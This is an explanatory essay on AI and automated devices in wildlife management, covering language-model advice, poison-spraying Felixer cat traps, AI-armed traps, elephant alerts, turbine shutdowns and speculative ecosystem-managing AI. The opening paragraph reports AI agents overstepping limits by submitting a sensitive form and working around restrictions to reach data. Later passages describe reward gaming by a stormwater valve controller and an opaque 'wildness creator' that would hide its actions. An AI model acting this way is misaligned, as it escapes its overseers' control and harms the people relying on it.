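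Agents with outside access can take actions that nobody wanted. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions to reach data, with minimal real-world impact. An agent that only summarises camera records needs permission to read them, but not to change them or send anything out.

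### Contaminated evidence and unchecked answers

Retrieval helps only if the documents are sound. Ammar and colleagues list contamination of the evidence base by AI-generated content among the main challenges for language models in ecology, but don't estimate how much there is. Even a few fabricated papers could do a lot of harm. Conservation Evidence has about four studies for each action tested (some studies cover several actions), so one or two invented trials could change the conclusion about a typical action. A model that retrieved such a trial would cite a real document and describe it accurately. The main defence is the people who compile the database, and they can judge a paper's methods more easily than whether the fieldwork took place.

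If a benchmark's questions or source material leaked into the training data, a high score may reflect memorisation and make the model look better than it is. Conservation Evidence is free to read online, and Iyer and colleagues think that the models' training data included relevant conservation literature. The models' scores of 63–70% from memory may therefore be a poor guide to how they would do on new findings. Nobody has measured how much of the score came from leakage. Ammar and colleagues recommend testing models on material published after their training, which would help to measure this.

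Language models are known to invent facts, but these ecological tests hardly measured how often they do. In Uryu's test, about 5% of the answers on where species live included a country name that wasn't on the permitted list, but some of those may have been other names for real countries. A better test would ask a model open-ended questions about untested actions and count the studies it made up.

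Ammar and colleagues also warn of "cognitive offloading", in which people rely on software instead of thinking for themselves. A manager who has read fifty accurate summaries may not open the sources for the next one. This too has yet to be shown in conservation, but it would be easy to measure. An agency could plant errors in some of the drafts its staff review and count how many they find, much as rangers can hide dummy snares to test how many a patrol finds.

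### Do the answers give weight to wild animals' welfare?

Existing tests of language models' attitudes to animals mostly concern farmed animals. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) uses 1,003 statements that treat animals as less important because of their species. Of these, 536 are about animals that people eat and 119 about hunting. According to a summary in *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026), leading models recognised such statements as speciesist but rarely condemned them.

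A test called ANIMA is more relevant to ecological advice. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a version with 26 questions that cover 13 ethical dimensions. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) uses another version, whose ten topics include wild animals and wildlife management. Each question in this version comes with two conclusions. One favours the animals, while the other acknowledges their welfare but gives priority to something else, such as current practice.

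This format suits questions about factory farms better than questions about eradications. On Gough Island, sparing the mice meant leaving them to eat seabird chicks, so people who care about welfare could defend either killing the mice or sparing them. A manager therefore couldn't learn from a high ANIMA score how a model weighs the suffering an intervention causes against the suffering it prevents. No published test seems to have measured this for current models, and there is little basis for saying that they give wild animals much weight or none.

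A test could use the two poisons from the island example, which kill the same number of cats, one in minutes and the other over days. Researchers would ask a model which one to buy, without mentioning suffering, and then raise the price of the faster poison until the recommendation changed. The price difference at that point would roughly measure how much weight the model gives to avoiding a slow death, and they could repeat the test with rats, crabs and ants. They should also try it with an agent that places the order. As *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* points out, text-only tests don't measure whether a model that shows concern for animals in its answers also acts on that concern when it uses tools.

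## Letting machines act on animals: traps, poison dispensers and warning systems

If an AI agent orders the wrong poison, the person who has to put it out may notice the mistake. A few devices classify an animal and act on it almost at once, so nobody has a chance to catch an error. Some only sound an alarm, but others kill the animal. The best studied is the Felixer, which Australian land managers use against feral cats.

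### How the Felixer works

Cats are hard to poison with bait because they prefer live prey. The Felixer is a machine that sprays cats with a poisonous gel as they walk past, and they swallow the gel when they lick their fur clean. It is placed beside a track, fence or creek bed.

The older models do this without any image recognition. Rickards, Read and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Felixer cat control device safe for marsupial carnivores?*, describe the rules. Four laser range-finders point across the track in a diamond pattern, and the device fires only if the animal

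- breaks both side beams at once, at about the same distance from the device
- doesn't break the top beam, as a taller animal would
- doesn't block the bottom beam for longer than a walking cat's legs would
- moves at about the speed of a cat or fox.

The device then shoots a cartridge of sticky gel at the animal's flank. Each cartridge now holds 8 milligrams of sodium fluoroacetate, a poison better known as 1080, which the cat swallows as it grooms. The Felixer also photographs whatever breaks its beams, whether or not it fires, so staff can check for mistakes. The newest model adds a camera with AI image recognition.

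### Thirty months in the Strzelecki Desert

The longest trial is Pedler, Read and colleagues' *Operational field trialling of Felixer™ grooming traps* (2024). They ran up to nine Felixers for 30 months in Sturt National Park, in the far north-west of New South Wales. John Read, who co-wrote this study and several others on the device, heads the company that develops it. The Felixers recorded 17,425 events:

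| What passed | Passes | Shots |
|---|---|---|
| Feral cats | 1,144 | 292 |
| Foxes | 4 | 1 |
| Red kangaroos | 1,191 | 8 |
| Euros (another kangaroo) | 39 | 1 |
| Greater bilbies (a threatened marsupial) | 164 | 1 |
| No visible animal | 3,527 | 1 (a tumbleweed) |
| Everything else | 11,356 | 0 |

The 11 wrong shots give a specificity of 99.93%. That figure is so high partly because most of the events were easy to classify, including 2,389 vehicles, 273 people and more than 5,500 small rodents, none of which look much like a cat to the sensors. About 4% of the 304 shots were at something other than a cat or fox.

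Shooting the wrong animal probably did little harm in this desert, where the native animals tolerate 1080 well. Pedler and colleagues calculate that a 25-kilogram red kangaroo would have to swallow the poison from ten cartridges to reach the dose that kills half the animals that take it. A 1.1-kilogram adult bilby would need one and a half. Scaled by weight, one cartridge would deliver that dose to a bilby of about 730 grams, so a young bilby would be in danger.

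Felixers failed to fire at cats far more often than they fired at the wrong target. They fired at only 26% of passing cats, because the rest were moving too fast, walked past at an angle or didn't meet one of the other rules for firing. Felixers fired at satellite-collared cats nine times, and the cat survived three of those times. One device had a faulty trigger latch, another fired 60 milliseconds late, and nobody found out what went wrong with the third. In 18 cases the device made a loud noise but released no gel, because staff hadn't loaded enough cartridges. After one of these blank shots, a collared male lived near Felixers for another nine months, and none of them photographed him again.

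Faults put the Felixers out of action for about 15–18% of the time, and every unit went back to the manufacturer at least once. Even so, cameras detected cats less often in the area with Felixers (19 detections per 100 nights) than in the neighbouring area without them (46). This is weak evidence of an effect, since there was only one pair of areas and fences partly enclosed the one with Felixers. The Felixers cost A$274 to A$597 per cat, close to the A$299 to A$571 for a professional shooter, but the Felixer figures are based on cats fired at rather than cats killed.

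Poisoned meat, the usual alternative, is much less selective. In an earlier study at the same site, foxes and dingoes took none of the 1080 poison baits meant for them, and birds removed 57.5%.

### Precision falls as control succeeds

Part of the trial took place in a 2,000-hectare fenced reserve meant to be free of cats. Cats got in twice, and each time staff placed up to five Felixers inside. Cats passed the devices seven times and bilbies 163 times. The Felixers fired at one cat and one bilby.

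Two shots are too few to estimate an error rate, but there is a general reason to expect more mistakes in such a place. Precision falls as the target gets rarer, and successful control makes cats rarer while native animals stay as common or even recover. The table starts from the trial's results, leaves out foxes and assumes that nothing changes except the number of cats:

| Passes by cats | Shots at cats | Wrong shots | Precision |
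|---|---|---|---|
| 1,144 | 292 | 11 | 96% |
| 114 | 29 | 11 | 73% |
| 11 | 3 | 11 | about 20% |
| 0 | 0 | 11 | 0% |

Specificity is about 99.93% in every row, so managers can't detect this from specificity alone. Low precision may still be acceptable, because one cat in a fenced reserve can kill many bilbies and a manager might well accept a wrong shot or two to get rid of it. But once the last cat has gone, every shot is a mistake, and it can take a while to be sure that it has gone. The second cat in the reserve probably climbed back out after a close encounter with a detection dog. Five Felixers stayed there for seven weeks as a precaution and recorded no cats.

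The share of cats fired at may fall too, because the survivors will include those that the device fails to recognise and those that avoid it. The first cat in the reserve was small, perhaps too small for the height of the sensors. It walked past a Felixer six times before one fired on the seventh, and its tracks showed that it had avoided the devices at other times. Managers can make this worse by using the Felixer as a last resort, because earlier attempts with cage and leghold traps probably make cats warier of new objects, a researcher told The Wildlife Society.

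An earlier trial found no measurable decline in the rate of firing. For *Effectiveness of the Felixer grooming trap for the control of feral cats*, Moseby, McGregor and Read put 20 Felixers in a fenced paddock in South Australia for six weeks. The devices fired at 33 of 43 passing cats and at none of 1,024 other animals and objects, and they killed nearly two-thirds of the cats. Six weeks may be too short for wariness to show.

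### Is the AI version safer?

In the Strzelecki trial, the AI model made no wrong shots in 601 trap-nights (one device running for one night is one trap-night). The older models had made 11 in 4,723. At that rate, the expected number in 601 nights is

601 × 11 / 4,723 ≈ 1.4.

If wrong shots happen independently and 1.4 were expected at the older models' rate, a model no safer than those would still have had none about 25% of the time (e^(−1.4)). By the rule of three, the result is compatible with a wrong shot on up to 0.5% of nights, twice the older models' rate. Showing with 95% confidence that the AI model was better would take nearly 1,300 nights without a wrong shot. Nights are also a crude measure, because the risk depends on how many kangaroos walk past.

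A better reason to be hopeful about the AI model is that the older models make more mistakes when set to target more cats. They have a "conservative" mode and a less cautious "standard" mode. In the desert, switching to standard mode roughly doubled the share of cats fired at, from 20–23% to 40–43%, but it also raised the share of kangaroos fired at from 0.41% to 2.25%. *Felixer™ grooming trap trial, 2020–23* (Wayne, Chambers and colleagues, 2023) found an even worse trade-off in the forests of Western Australia. Standard mode targeted 42% of cats instead of 31%, but the rate of wrong targets rose about 30-fold, from 1 in 4,296 detections to 28 in 3,733.

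The AI model fired at 44% of cats, about as many as the older models in standard mode. It would be an improvement if its error rate is as low as theirs in conservative mode. A larger trial of the AI version ran in the same Western Australian forests in 2025 and 2026. Page reports in *Deploying AI in the war against feral cats* that cat activity fell, but scientists are still analysing the data.

### From the desert to islands and forests

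The Felixer's first designers had the desert in mind, and its error rate there is a poor guide to other places. Rickards and colleagues tested it in Tasmania with the poison switched off, so that it only recorded what it would have shot:

| Animal | Passes | Share targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Feral cat | not listed here | 48% |
| Tasmanian devil | 528 | 23% |
| Common wombat | 25 | 12% |
| Eastern grey kangaroo | 45 | 7% |
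| Spotted-tailed quoll | 507 | 0.2% |
| Eastern quoll | 154 | 0% |

Quolls seemed to be at less risk than the researchers had expected, given that these native carnivores are about the size and shape of a cat. They usually ran past, and a spotted-tailed quoll's legs are so short that its body probably blocks the bottom beam. Devils, which are endangered, are closer to cats in shape and gait. Where devils pass a Felixer twice as often as cats do, about half its shots would be at devils.

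The poison's effect also varies between species. A dose of 4.2 milligrams per kilogram kills half of the devils that swallow it, so one cartridge is that dangerous only to devils under about 1.9 kilograms, which is smaller than the youngest independent ones. The equivalent dose for eastern grey kangaroos is 0.29 milligrams per kilogram, so one cartridge could kill half of those that weigh 28 kilograms and a larger share of smaller ones. An error that is nearly harmless to a red kangaroo in the desert could easily kill an eastern grey in a forest.

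Managers can't currently use Felixers on mainland Tasmania. Cradle Coast's *Improving Felixer cat control technology for use in Tasmanian Devil habitat* describes a project to train the AI model to recognise devils, which might eventually allow Felixers to be used there.

Elsewhere the evidence is more anecdotal. The anthropologist Mardi Reardon-Smith reports in *The bush turkey among the cats* (2025) that when the device moved from the desert to places such as Kangaroo Island and the rainforests of Queensland, it fired at koalas, bush turkeys, wallabies and lambs. The manufacturer added the AI camera in response. Reardon-Smith gives no error rates. AuManufacturing reports that the first rainforest trial targeted no native species in six months.

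Staff who move the AI model to a new site usually run it as a camera for several months and arm it only once it stops misidentifying the local animals. This takes a lot of work, and many buyers expect to use it immediately. One national parks employee told Reardon-Smith that "everyone wants the output, but no one wants to train the algorithm". The ground also matters, because the beams have to cross an animal at the right height. Reardon-Smith watched a ranger level a rainforest clearing by dragging a shovel over it. The Felixer that fired at the bilby in the Strzelecki Desert stood where staff had dragged the ground smooth to look for cat tracks.

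### New Zealand's traps and the firing threshold

New Zealand is trying to get rid of its introduced rats, stoats and possums, and several groups there are testing traps with built-in image recognition. One, the AT520-AI, has a proximity sensor that starts the camera when an animal approaches. Its makers told NZ Herald that the software classifies each picture in about a twentieth of a second and arms the trap only if it recognises a pest. According to Predator Free NZ's *Next-gen traps built for NZ’s toughest terrain*, the default is to arm the trap at 80% confidence.

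At a score of 80%, the trap would be wrong once for every four times it was right. So, by the earlier rule for choosing thresholds, that setting makes sense only if killing the wrong animal is at most four times as bad as missing a pest.

| Arming threshold | A wrong kill is at most this many times as bad as a missed pest |
|---|---|
| 80% | 4 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |

The 80% threshold implies that killing a kea, an endangered parrot, is only four times as bad as missing a rat, which few conservationists would accept. The threshold is even harder to justify because a missed rat often comes back. If a trap has a 90% chance of catching it later, missing it once does only a tenth of the harm of leaving it alive for good, so the threshold makes sense only if killing a kea is less than half as bad as leaving a rat alive for good. However, missing the last pregnant stoat on an island could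 undo years of work, which would justify a much lower threshold.

All this assumes that the scores are calibrated. If pictures that score 80% show a pest 99.9% of the time, the implied ratio is 999, and if they show one 60% of the time, it is 1.5. To choose a threshold sensibly, a manager needs to know how often pictures with a given score show a pest among the local animals.

A single threshold also treats all wrong kills alike, although killing a kea is much worse than killing a common blackbird. To address this, the AT520-AI has a second layer that locks the whole trap for a set period if the software identifies a protected bird such as a kea or a weka (a flightless rail). A kea that stays near the trap may appear in dozens of pictures, and one of them could look enough like a possum to arm it. The lock-out prevents this if the software has already recognised the kea in an earlier picture.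 But both layers depend on the same camera and software, so neither would protect a kea that the classifier consistently mistook for a possum.

A project at Te Kinga, on the South Island's West Coast, set out unarmed traps for a year and monitored them with cameras before arming any. No kea touched them. This suggests that kea rarely visit the traps, but it didn't test what the software would do if a kea put its head inside one.

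Predator Free NZ's *Can AI help catch the last stoat?* describes a more cautious device, the Multi-trap. Users usually set its threshold at about 95%, and the trap must identify a pest three separate times before it fires. All three identifications would be wrong only once in 8,000 times if each had an independent 5% chance of error, but three pictures of the same bird in the same light are far from independent, so the true figure could be much closer to one in 20. On Waiheke Island, the traps spent several months only collecting data, and the manager there says they never identified a weka or any other non-target animal as a pest.

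The largest public test is a trial on the Heaphy Track, a popular walking route. The Department of Conservation's *AI traps for Heaphy a first for DOC* (March 2026) announced 35 AI traps around three huts and another 40 near two populations of critically endangered snails, which rats eat. The new traps need a visit only once a year, while staff checked the old ones monthly or every four months. This saves a lot of labour, but a wrong kill could go unnoticed for a year unless the trap sends back a picture of it.

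### Elephant alerts and turbine shutdowns

False positives do much less harm when a system only gives a warning, so it makes sense to set the threshold low. The elephant cameras in West Bengal use a threshold of 20%, compared with 80% for the New Zealand trap. According to *Promoting Human-Elephant Coexistence through Integration of AI, Real-Time Alerts, and Rapid Response* (Rastogi et al., 2024), the forest department wanted to miss as few elephants as possible. With calibrated scores, a 20% threshold makes sense only if missing an elephant is at least four times as bad as a false detection. A second program on a server then checks each picture and removes most of the false detections before anyone gets an alert.

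Response teams reached the elephants in 18 minutes on average, compared with 178 when they relied on messages from villagers. The teams went out for 40% of the alerts. For the rest, rangers judged from the elephants' location and direction that the animals weren't heading for a village.

Elephants killed or injured nobody in the monitored area during the season with the cameras. In the same months of the four previous years, they had killed 12 people and injured 18, or about 7.5 casualties a season, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the difference. But the earlier figures cover four forest ranges, while the figure for the camera season covers the land within 4–5 kilometres of the cameras, and these may not be the same area. The study had no comparison area without cameras, and the forest department changed its response procedures at the same time. Several of the researchers also work for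 the companies that make the system. The alerts very probably helped teams arrive sooner, but it is unclear how many injuries that prevented.

Claims for other systems are often weaker. A headline in OECD's *AI System Prevents Elephant Deaths on Railway Tracks in Tamil Nadu* (2025) credits a warning system with 6,000 safe elephant crossings. Most of those elephants would presumably have crossed safely anyway, so a better measure is how many trains hit elephants before and after the system was installed.

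Some non-lethal systems act without waiting for a person. Since September 2026, a system at a site in Kenya has opened a valve on the water supply to a shared community well when it detects an elephant, according to *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026). A false alarm there presumably wastes some water. Elephants get used to automatic sirens and lights, so each unnecessary use may make the next one less effective.

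Wind farms use automatic shutdowns to protect birds. Choi and colleagues estimated in 2020 that turbines in North America kill 140,000 to 679,000 birds and 600,000 to 949,000 bats a year. A system called IdentiFlight tracks flying birds with pairs of cameras, estimates their size and distance, and looks for eagles up to a kilometre away. If an eagle seems likely to hit a turbine, the system temporarily stops the blades. An eagle flying at 15 metres a second covers a kilometre in just over a minute, so there is no time to ask a person.

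The designers deliberately made IdentiFlight more likely to mistake another bird for an eagle than the reverse, because an unnecessary shutdown only loses some electricity. If an eagle's death is 99 times as bad as a needless shutdown, the turbine should stop whenever the chance of a collision is above 1%.

Wind turbines kill more bats than birds, but bats are small and fly at night, which makes them much harder for a camera to identify in time. Thermal cameras might help. A simpler method is to stop turbines when collisions are most likely. This also protects animals that no camera can identify, but it loses more electricity. Eagles have had the most attention largely because wind farms can face legal penalties for killing them. Someone who counts each animal's life equally would put far more effort into protecting bats.

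### The starfish robot

The crown-of-thorns starfish is native to the Great Barrier Reef, but in outbreaks it eats coral faster than the coral can grow back. Researchers at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) built an underwater robot, COTSbot, to find the starfish and inject them with bile salts, which kill them. QUT's *COTSbot eliminating invasive reef species* says the design allows for more than 200 injections in an eight-hour search. In the reef trials, the robot could not inject a starfish until a person had verified the identification. QUT's *Robot reef protector sees a new way to check Great Barrier Reef* (2018) announced that a smaller successor, RangerBot, was ready for testing.

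Neither robot seems to have become part of routine control. Dunn (2024), in *Crown of Thorns Starfish On the Great Barrier Reef*, found no video of either robot injecting a starfish and no mention of RangerBot doing so after 2018. Dunn works for a company that sells rival drones, but official sources from 2025 suggest the same. The Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority (2025) reports more than 73,000 starfish killed in 3,448 cull dives. Most new technology for the programme is for detection, as in Bainbridge, Armin and colleagues' *The COTS Surveillance System (CSS)* (2025). The Great Barrier Reef Foundation's *Expanding our toolkit in the fight against crown-of-thorns starfish* says the aim is to guide the human control teams to places with many starfish.

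This division of labour may be sensible. Dunn cites figures that work out at about three starfish per diver-hour in 2023–24. COTSbot's design would allow 25 injections an hour, but that figure covers only how fast the robot could inject. If divers spend most of their time searching, a machine that identifies where to dive could save much of that time without killing any starfish.

### How the animals die

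The six collared cats that died in the Strzelecki Desert travelled 230–700 metres after the shot. The four with usable times of death stopped moving after 1.5 to 7 hours, or about 3.4 hours on average. These times are approximate because the collars reported positions only once an hour. The collars also can't show when a cat first felt ill or lost consciousness, which matters more for its welfare than when it stopped moving.

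Rickards and colleagues list the effects of a dose too small to kill: loss of coordination, seizures, lethargy, retching and spasms. The poison leaves a mammal's body within about 8 to 24 hours. An animal that is poisoned by mistake and survives may therefore be unable, for up to about a day, to defend itself, feed its young or keep away from cars. Counting only deaths would miss this harm. A poisoned cat's kittens may also starve, and no device records those deaths.

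ASME's *Underwater Drone Hunts Coral-Eating Crown-of-Thorns Starfish* describes how an injected starfish dies within hours and falls apart limb by limb. Nobody knows whether it suffers. Divers kill tens of thousands of starfish, so anyone who thinks there is even a small chance that they are sentient has some reason to prefer a faster method.

Machines could also make killing less cruel. Unlike an ordinary trap, the Multi-trap checks that the animal is in the right position for a humane kill before it fires, and it meets New Zealand's Class A welfare standard. A Felixer can control only whether it fires, so greater accuracy would not make its poison, 1080, kill a cat any faster.

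### The case for and against killing

The case for killing cats is based on the harm they do to other animals. Page writes that a feral cat kills about two animals a day, and that cats were a significant factor in 27 of the 47 known extinctions of Australian reptiles, birds and mammals. People whose goal is to keep species alive usually consider this enough reason to kill cats.

For someone concerned with individual welfare, whether to poison a cat depends on how its suffering compares with that of the prey it would otherwise catch. Suppose each animal a cat catches suffers for five minutes, as intensely as a poisoned cat does. At two catches a day, the prey suffer for ten minutes a day, so a cat that takes 3.4 hours to die suffers as much as its prey would have in about 20 days. If its death spares other animals for much longer than that, killing it reduces suffering overall.

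The calculation's assumptions strongly favour killing. It assumes that prey animals that escape the cat don't suffer later, though all of them eventually die and some will starve or be caught by another predator. It also assumes that no other cat takes the dead one's place. In the Western Australian forests, the change in cat detections after the Felixers were armed ranged from a 49% fall to a 4% rise. Detections fell significantly relative to a comparison site in only one of four trials. Wayne and colleagues think cats from outside may have moved in quickly. If a new cat arrives within days, managers have caused a painful death while making native animals hardly any safer.

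The alternatives also have problems. Fences work only for small areas. Neutering and releasing cats takes a lot of effort, the cats keep hunting, and people disagree about how good their lives are. On a strict animal-rights view, the killing is wrong even if it works, whether a ranger or a machine does it. In practice, though, a ranger can hold fire on seeing a collar, whereas the Felixer's beams measure only a cat's outline and speed, and a lost pet has the same outline as a feral cat.

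The welfare case for killing cats is therefore strongest on islands and inside fences, where no new cats can replace the dead ones. But the last few cats are also hardest to hit there, and a growing share of the shots will be at the animals the fence is there to protect.

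## Deciding how far delegation should go: whole ecosystems and more capable AI

A Felixer decides only whether to fire at the animal in front of it, while people choose where to put it, which species it targets and when to remove it. A few researchers have asked what would happen if a machine also made those choices, for every species in an area, and whether more capable AI would make that a good idea.

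### The wildness creator

In 2017 the landscape architect Bradley Cantrell, the historian Laura Martin and the ecologist Erle Ellis observed that, paradoxically, keeping a place free of human influence takes more and more human work. They imagined handing that work to a machine they called a "wildness creator". Inhabiting the Anthropocene's *Designing Autonomy* (2017), a review of their paper, quotes their definition of it as a deep-learning system that controls equipment for sensing and changing the environment, and that promotes nonhuman influences while countering all human ones. It might block artificial light, cancel noise, filter out pollution or send drones to cull invasive species. It would learn its own methods. According to Zona-M's *Automatic Wildness Creators?* (2020), visitors wouldn't notice it working, and in time nobody would understand how it worked.

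The three authors weren't recommending this. In Ed Yong's Atlantic article *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Cantrell says "That's not the direction I want to see us going" and calls the paper partly tongue-in-cheek. They wanted conservationists to look at their own habits. Ellis told Yong that people who maintain natural places tend to over-curate them, so everything ends up matching what some human culture thinks important. A machine that learned for itself might find methods that would never occur to a person.

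The obvious difficulty is choosing the goal. Inhabiting the Anthropocene contrasts the wildness creator with a driverless car, which has a clear destination and clear rules of the road. If one species became very abundant, could the wildness creator cull it or make it less fertile? Should it favour rare species, common ones or a particular mixture? The review credits Victor Galaz and a co-author, who replied to the paper in *‘New Wilderness’ Requires Algorithmic Transparency* (2017), with the point that choosing among such goals always involves values. Chapman, Scoville and colleagues (2022), in *Power and Accountability in Reinforcement Learning Applications to Environmental Policy*, add that whoever lists the possible states and actions shapes the result before anyone writes a reward.

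Reducing human influence is a goal like any other, and an odd one from the animals' point of view. An AI system pursuing it would probably kill the mice on Gough Island, because people brought them there, and would do nothing for a native animal starving in a hard winter. It might also treat veterinary care as human influence to be reduced.

The system's secrecy is a worse flaw than its goal, because nobody can check a policy for reward gaming if the system is designed to hide what it does. Zona-M objects that this secrecy would also stop people from learning how nature works, and would let polluters leave the cleanup to a machine. Eric Higgs, who studies ecology and philosophy, told Yong that conservation succeeds only where people care for their land, and that the idea contradicts this.

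Animals might also evolve in response to a wildness creator, as Inhabiting the Anthropocene predicts. Heavy fishing has changed the age at which some fish mature. If a wildness creator fed animals that looked weak, for instance, those better at looking weak would leave more young.

In *Cultivated Wildness*, Zhang and Cantrell (2023) imagine many learning systems with different aims, each adjusting to the others, instead of the single all-controlling machine in Cantrell's earlier work. They also point out that people already manage much of what we call wilderness. In Florida's Everglades, for example, engineers control the water with gates, pumps and thousands of miles of canals.

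Scientists at the University of Virginia trained a program to run the valves of two stormwater ponds in a simulator, rewarding it for preventing floods and for keeping the ponds at a set depth. After rain, the program opened and closed the valves repeatedly, which held the ponds at the right level but caused small floods downstream. This is Zhang and Cantrell's best example of a machine's originality, and they welcome it as a strategy that planners might learn from. It can also serve as a warning, since someone living downstream might see it as reward gaming.

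### What more capable AI would speed up

An AI can't manage a whole ecosystem well unless somebody knows how its actions affect the animals. The strategy director of Wild Animal Initiative expects "transformative AI", meaning AI that surpasses the most highly trained people at mental work, to speed up research on this question unevenly. Theory, modelling and the analysis of recordings would speed up first, because they need mostly computing and thought. Experiments on live animals would speed up later, because software can't catch animals or take blood samples, and robots that could do so may come much later.

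Abraham Rowe reaches a similar view in *Three necessary pillars for wild animal welfare at scale* (2026). Rowe co-founded Wild Animal Initiative and is married to a member of its staff, so this isn't an independent opinion, but the details are useful. Validating one measure of welfare may mean testing it on dozens or hundreds of species, mostly by handling them. AI could improve ecosystem modelling a lot, but data are lacking. Madingley, probably the most ambitious general ecosystem model, sorts living things into nine broad groups and divides the world into blocks of about 100 square kilometres. One block can hold some 10 trillion insects and other arthropods. The largest database of species interactions has about 120,000 interactions for 7,000 kinds of organism, or half a percent of the possible pairs, although most of those organisms never meet. It often omits the strength of an interaction,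 which decided whether the bird gained or lost in the three-species example with the top predator.

Suppose a safe intervention needs ten years of theory, ten of modelling and twenty of field trials, one after another. If AI did the theory and modelling ten times faster, the total would fall from 40 years to 22. Even if both were instant, the field trials would still take 20 years.

Wild Animal Initiative's strategist concludes that researchers who expect transformative AI soon should leave some modelling problems to it, spend more of their own time on physiology and fieldwork, and collect baseline data now. The advice to collect baseline data seems stronger than the advice to postpone modelling, because it holds even if the forecast about AI is wrong, and no future system will be able to count the insects of 2026. Postponing modelling is riskier because, although little is lost if transformative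 AI is a year away, if it takes decades many animals will have lived and died without help that ordinary research might have provided. The strategist therefore prefers a mixed programme, and would make modelling a high priority if transformative AI were certain not to come.

Research on wild animal welfare is still at an early stage. Wild Animal Initiative's *WAI is starting phase 3 of field building* (2026) reports that most projects the organization has funded haven't published their results yet and that few build on one another. New grants will start with basic biology, then move to validating a measure, studying welfare in the wild, and only then testing an intervention. In one current project, researchers are giving wild mice a deworming drug and checking whether their welfare improves.

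### The case for intervening

The moral argument for intervening follows from the welfare view that suffering matters whatever causes it. People who would free a deer caught in a fence also have some reason to cure it of a disease, if they can do so without making things worse.

Faunalytics' *Should Humans Prevent Wild Animal Suffering?* summarises an author's answers to the usual objections to intervening in nature. One objection is that nobody knows what would happen. The author replies that governments act under uncertainty in wars and pandemics, where nobody thinks ignorance is always a reason to do nothing. Another is that causing harm is worse than allowing it. The author thinks this may be true, but that it doesn't rule out acting when the problem is severe and acting is more likely to help than to harm. A third is that people have a dreadful record of intervening in nature. The author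 replies that those past projects mostly relied on less developed science, and that they had economic or conservation goals and none aimed to improve animals' lives.

Rowe adds that leaving nature alone isn't really an option, because people already intervene in the lives of vast numbers of wild animals through farms, roads and cities, without measuring the effects. Nobody knows whether these changes make the animals' lives better or worse.

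Rowe also estimates what the research might be worth. In the model, about $240 million pays for the science and one intervention on 1.9 million acres. If the plan works, the intervention makes the animals' lives 1% better for one to five years, but the chance of it working is only 1 in 200. Even so, the plan comes out about ten times as cost-effective as campaigns for cage-free eggs, with a 27% chance of being less cost-effective. The result depends on the enormous number of mostly tiny animals on the land. The inputs Rowe lists include a chance of failure but no chance of making the animals worse off, which is what critics of intervention fear most.

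### The case against

Many supporters of intervention accept the argument from ignorance. Wild Animal Initiative's strategist feels "pretty clueless" about the typical quality of life in the wild, and Rowe thinks that nobody can yet confidently intervene on a large scale. They conclude that scientists should find out more. A sceptic can reply that scientists may never find out enough. If researchers can't tell whether a short life is worth living, as in the contraceptive example, they can't learn whether preventing it was kind by counting animals.

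Knock-on effects make this worse. If food limits a population and a vaccine ends a disease that killed a third of it, more animals survive to compete for the same food, and some starve. *Improving wild animal welfare reliably*, an online discussion, includes the argument that in such a population the disease would have to be much worse than starvation for the vaccine to be worthwhile. The disease only has to be worse than the death likely to replace it, but to identify that death, managers need the kind of forecast that ecosystem models have so far made badly.

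The argument from wildness is different, because no amount of research would answer it. Multispecies Salon describes wild animals as "uncolonized others", a phrase borrowed from the philosopher Val Plumwood. It argues that people owe the most to the animals most distant from them and least like them, and should resist dominating those animals. On this view, a perfectly informed machine that managed all wild animals for their own good would still wrong them, much as a kind and competent empire wrongs the people it rules.

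The comparison works best for animals that run their own lives for some time, such as an adult fox, and is weaker for a hatchling that dies within an hour. Defenders of wildness might answer that they are protecting a way of living together as well as each animal's choices, but then they have to explain why the hatchling should suffer for it.

The last objection is that people may fix goals too early. Lizka and West (2025), in *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, worry that laws or agreements made as powerful AI arrives could last for a very long time. A well-meant rule that historical practices must continue might preserve farming or wildlife roughly as they are now, whatever people later learned about the animals' lives. A rule that machines must minimise suffering could be just as bad, since a machine might satisfy it by leaving no animals at all. Lizka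 and West also warn that efforts to give AI systems animal-friendly values could backfire. Wild Animal Initiative's strategist has the same concern about values such as autonomy, which might not improve animals' lives. The strategist would prefer AI that keeps learning.

More capable AI would help most with answering the argument from ignorance, and much less with the argument from wildness. It would also make setting the wrong goal more dangerous, because a better optimiser pursues a bad goal more thoroughly.

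### Why scale changes the risk

Suppose 100 reserves each use a program with a 5% chance of a serious hidden fault. If every reserve uses a different program and the faults are independent, about five reserves will be affected and the rest can learn from them. If all 100 use the same program, the expected number is still five, but there is a 95% chance that no reserve is affected and a 5% chance that all of them are. A shared program also looks safe for longer, because people don't see early failures at other reserves.

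Treating every place at once also leaves no untreated place for comparison. If managers vaccinated every fox on a continent and fox numbers then fell, they would struggle to separate the effect of the vaccine from that of the weather, just as ecologists have struggled to separate the effects of the cats and the virus on Macquarie Island.

Some effects also outlast the organisation responsible for them. A programme can lose its funding or its supplier, as when Macquarie's managers could no longer get the virus they used, while the ecosystem is still responding to the programme's earlier actions.

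### Gene drives as a test case

A gene drive is a piece of DNA that passes to more than the usual half of an animal's offspring. The engineered kind cuts the matching place on the partner chromosome, and the cell repairs the cut by copying in the drive. If q is the share of gene copies in the population that carry the drive and c is the share of copying attempts that succeed, the share in the next generation is

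q′ = q + cq(1 − q).

This simple version assumes that the animals mate at random and that the drive doesn't affect their survival or fertility. With c = 0.95, a drive that starts at 1% reaches 7% after three generations, 42% after six and 98% after nine. An ordinary gene with no effect on survival would stay at about 1%. If the drive starts at one copy in 10,000, it needs about seven more generations. Keeping an escape small therefore delays the spread but may not prevent it, although a single escaped animal could easily die before it breeds.

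A drive can carry a gene that makes females sterile, which slows its spread but can make the population collapse. Such drives have wiped out caged populations of malaria mosquitoes within about a dozen generations. Drives have copied themselves less reliably in mice. As of late 2025, nobody had released an engineered gene drive into the wild. Burkina Faso's government had stopped the best-known project developing gene drives for mosquitoes that August. In October, members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature narrowly rejected a moratorium on releasing genetically engineered wild species.

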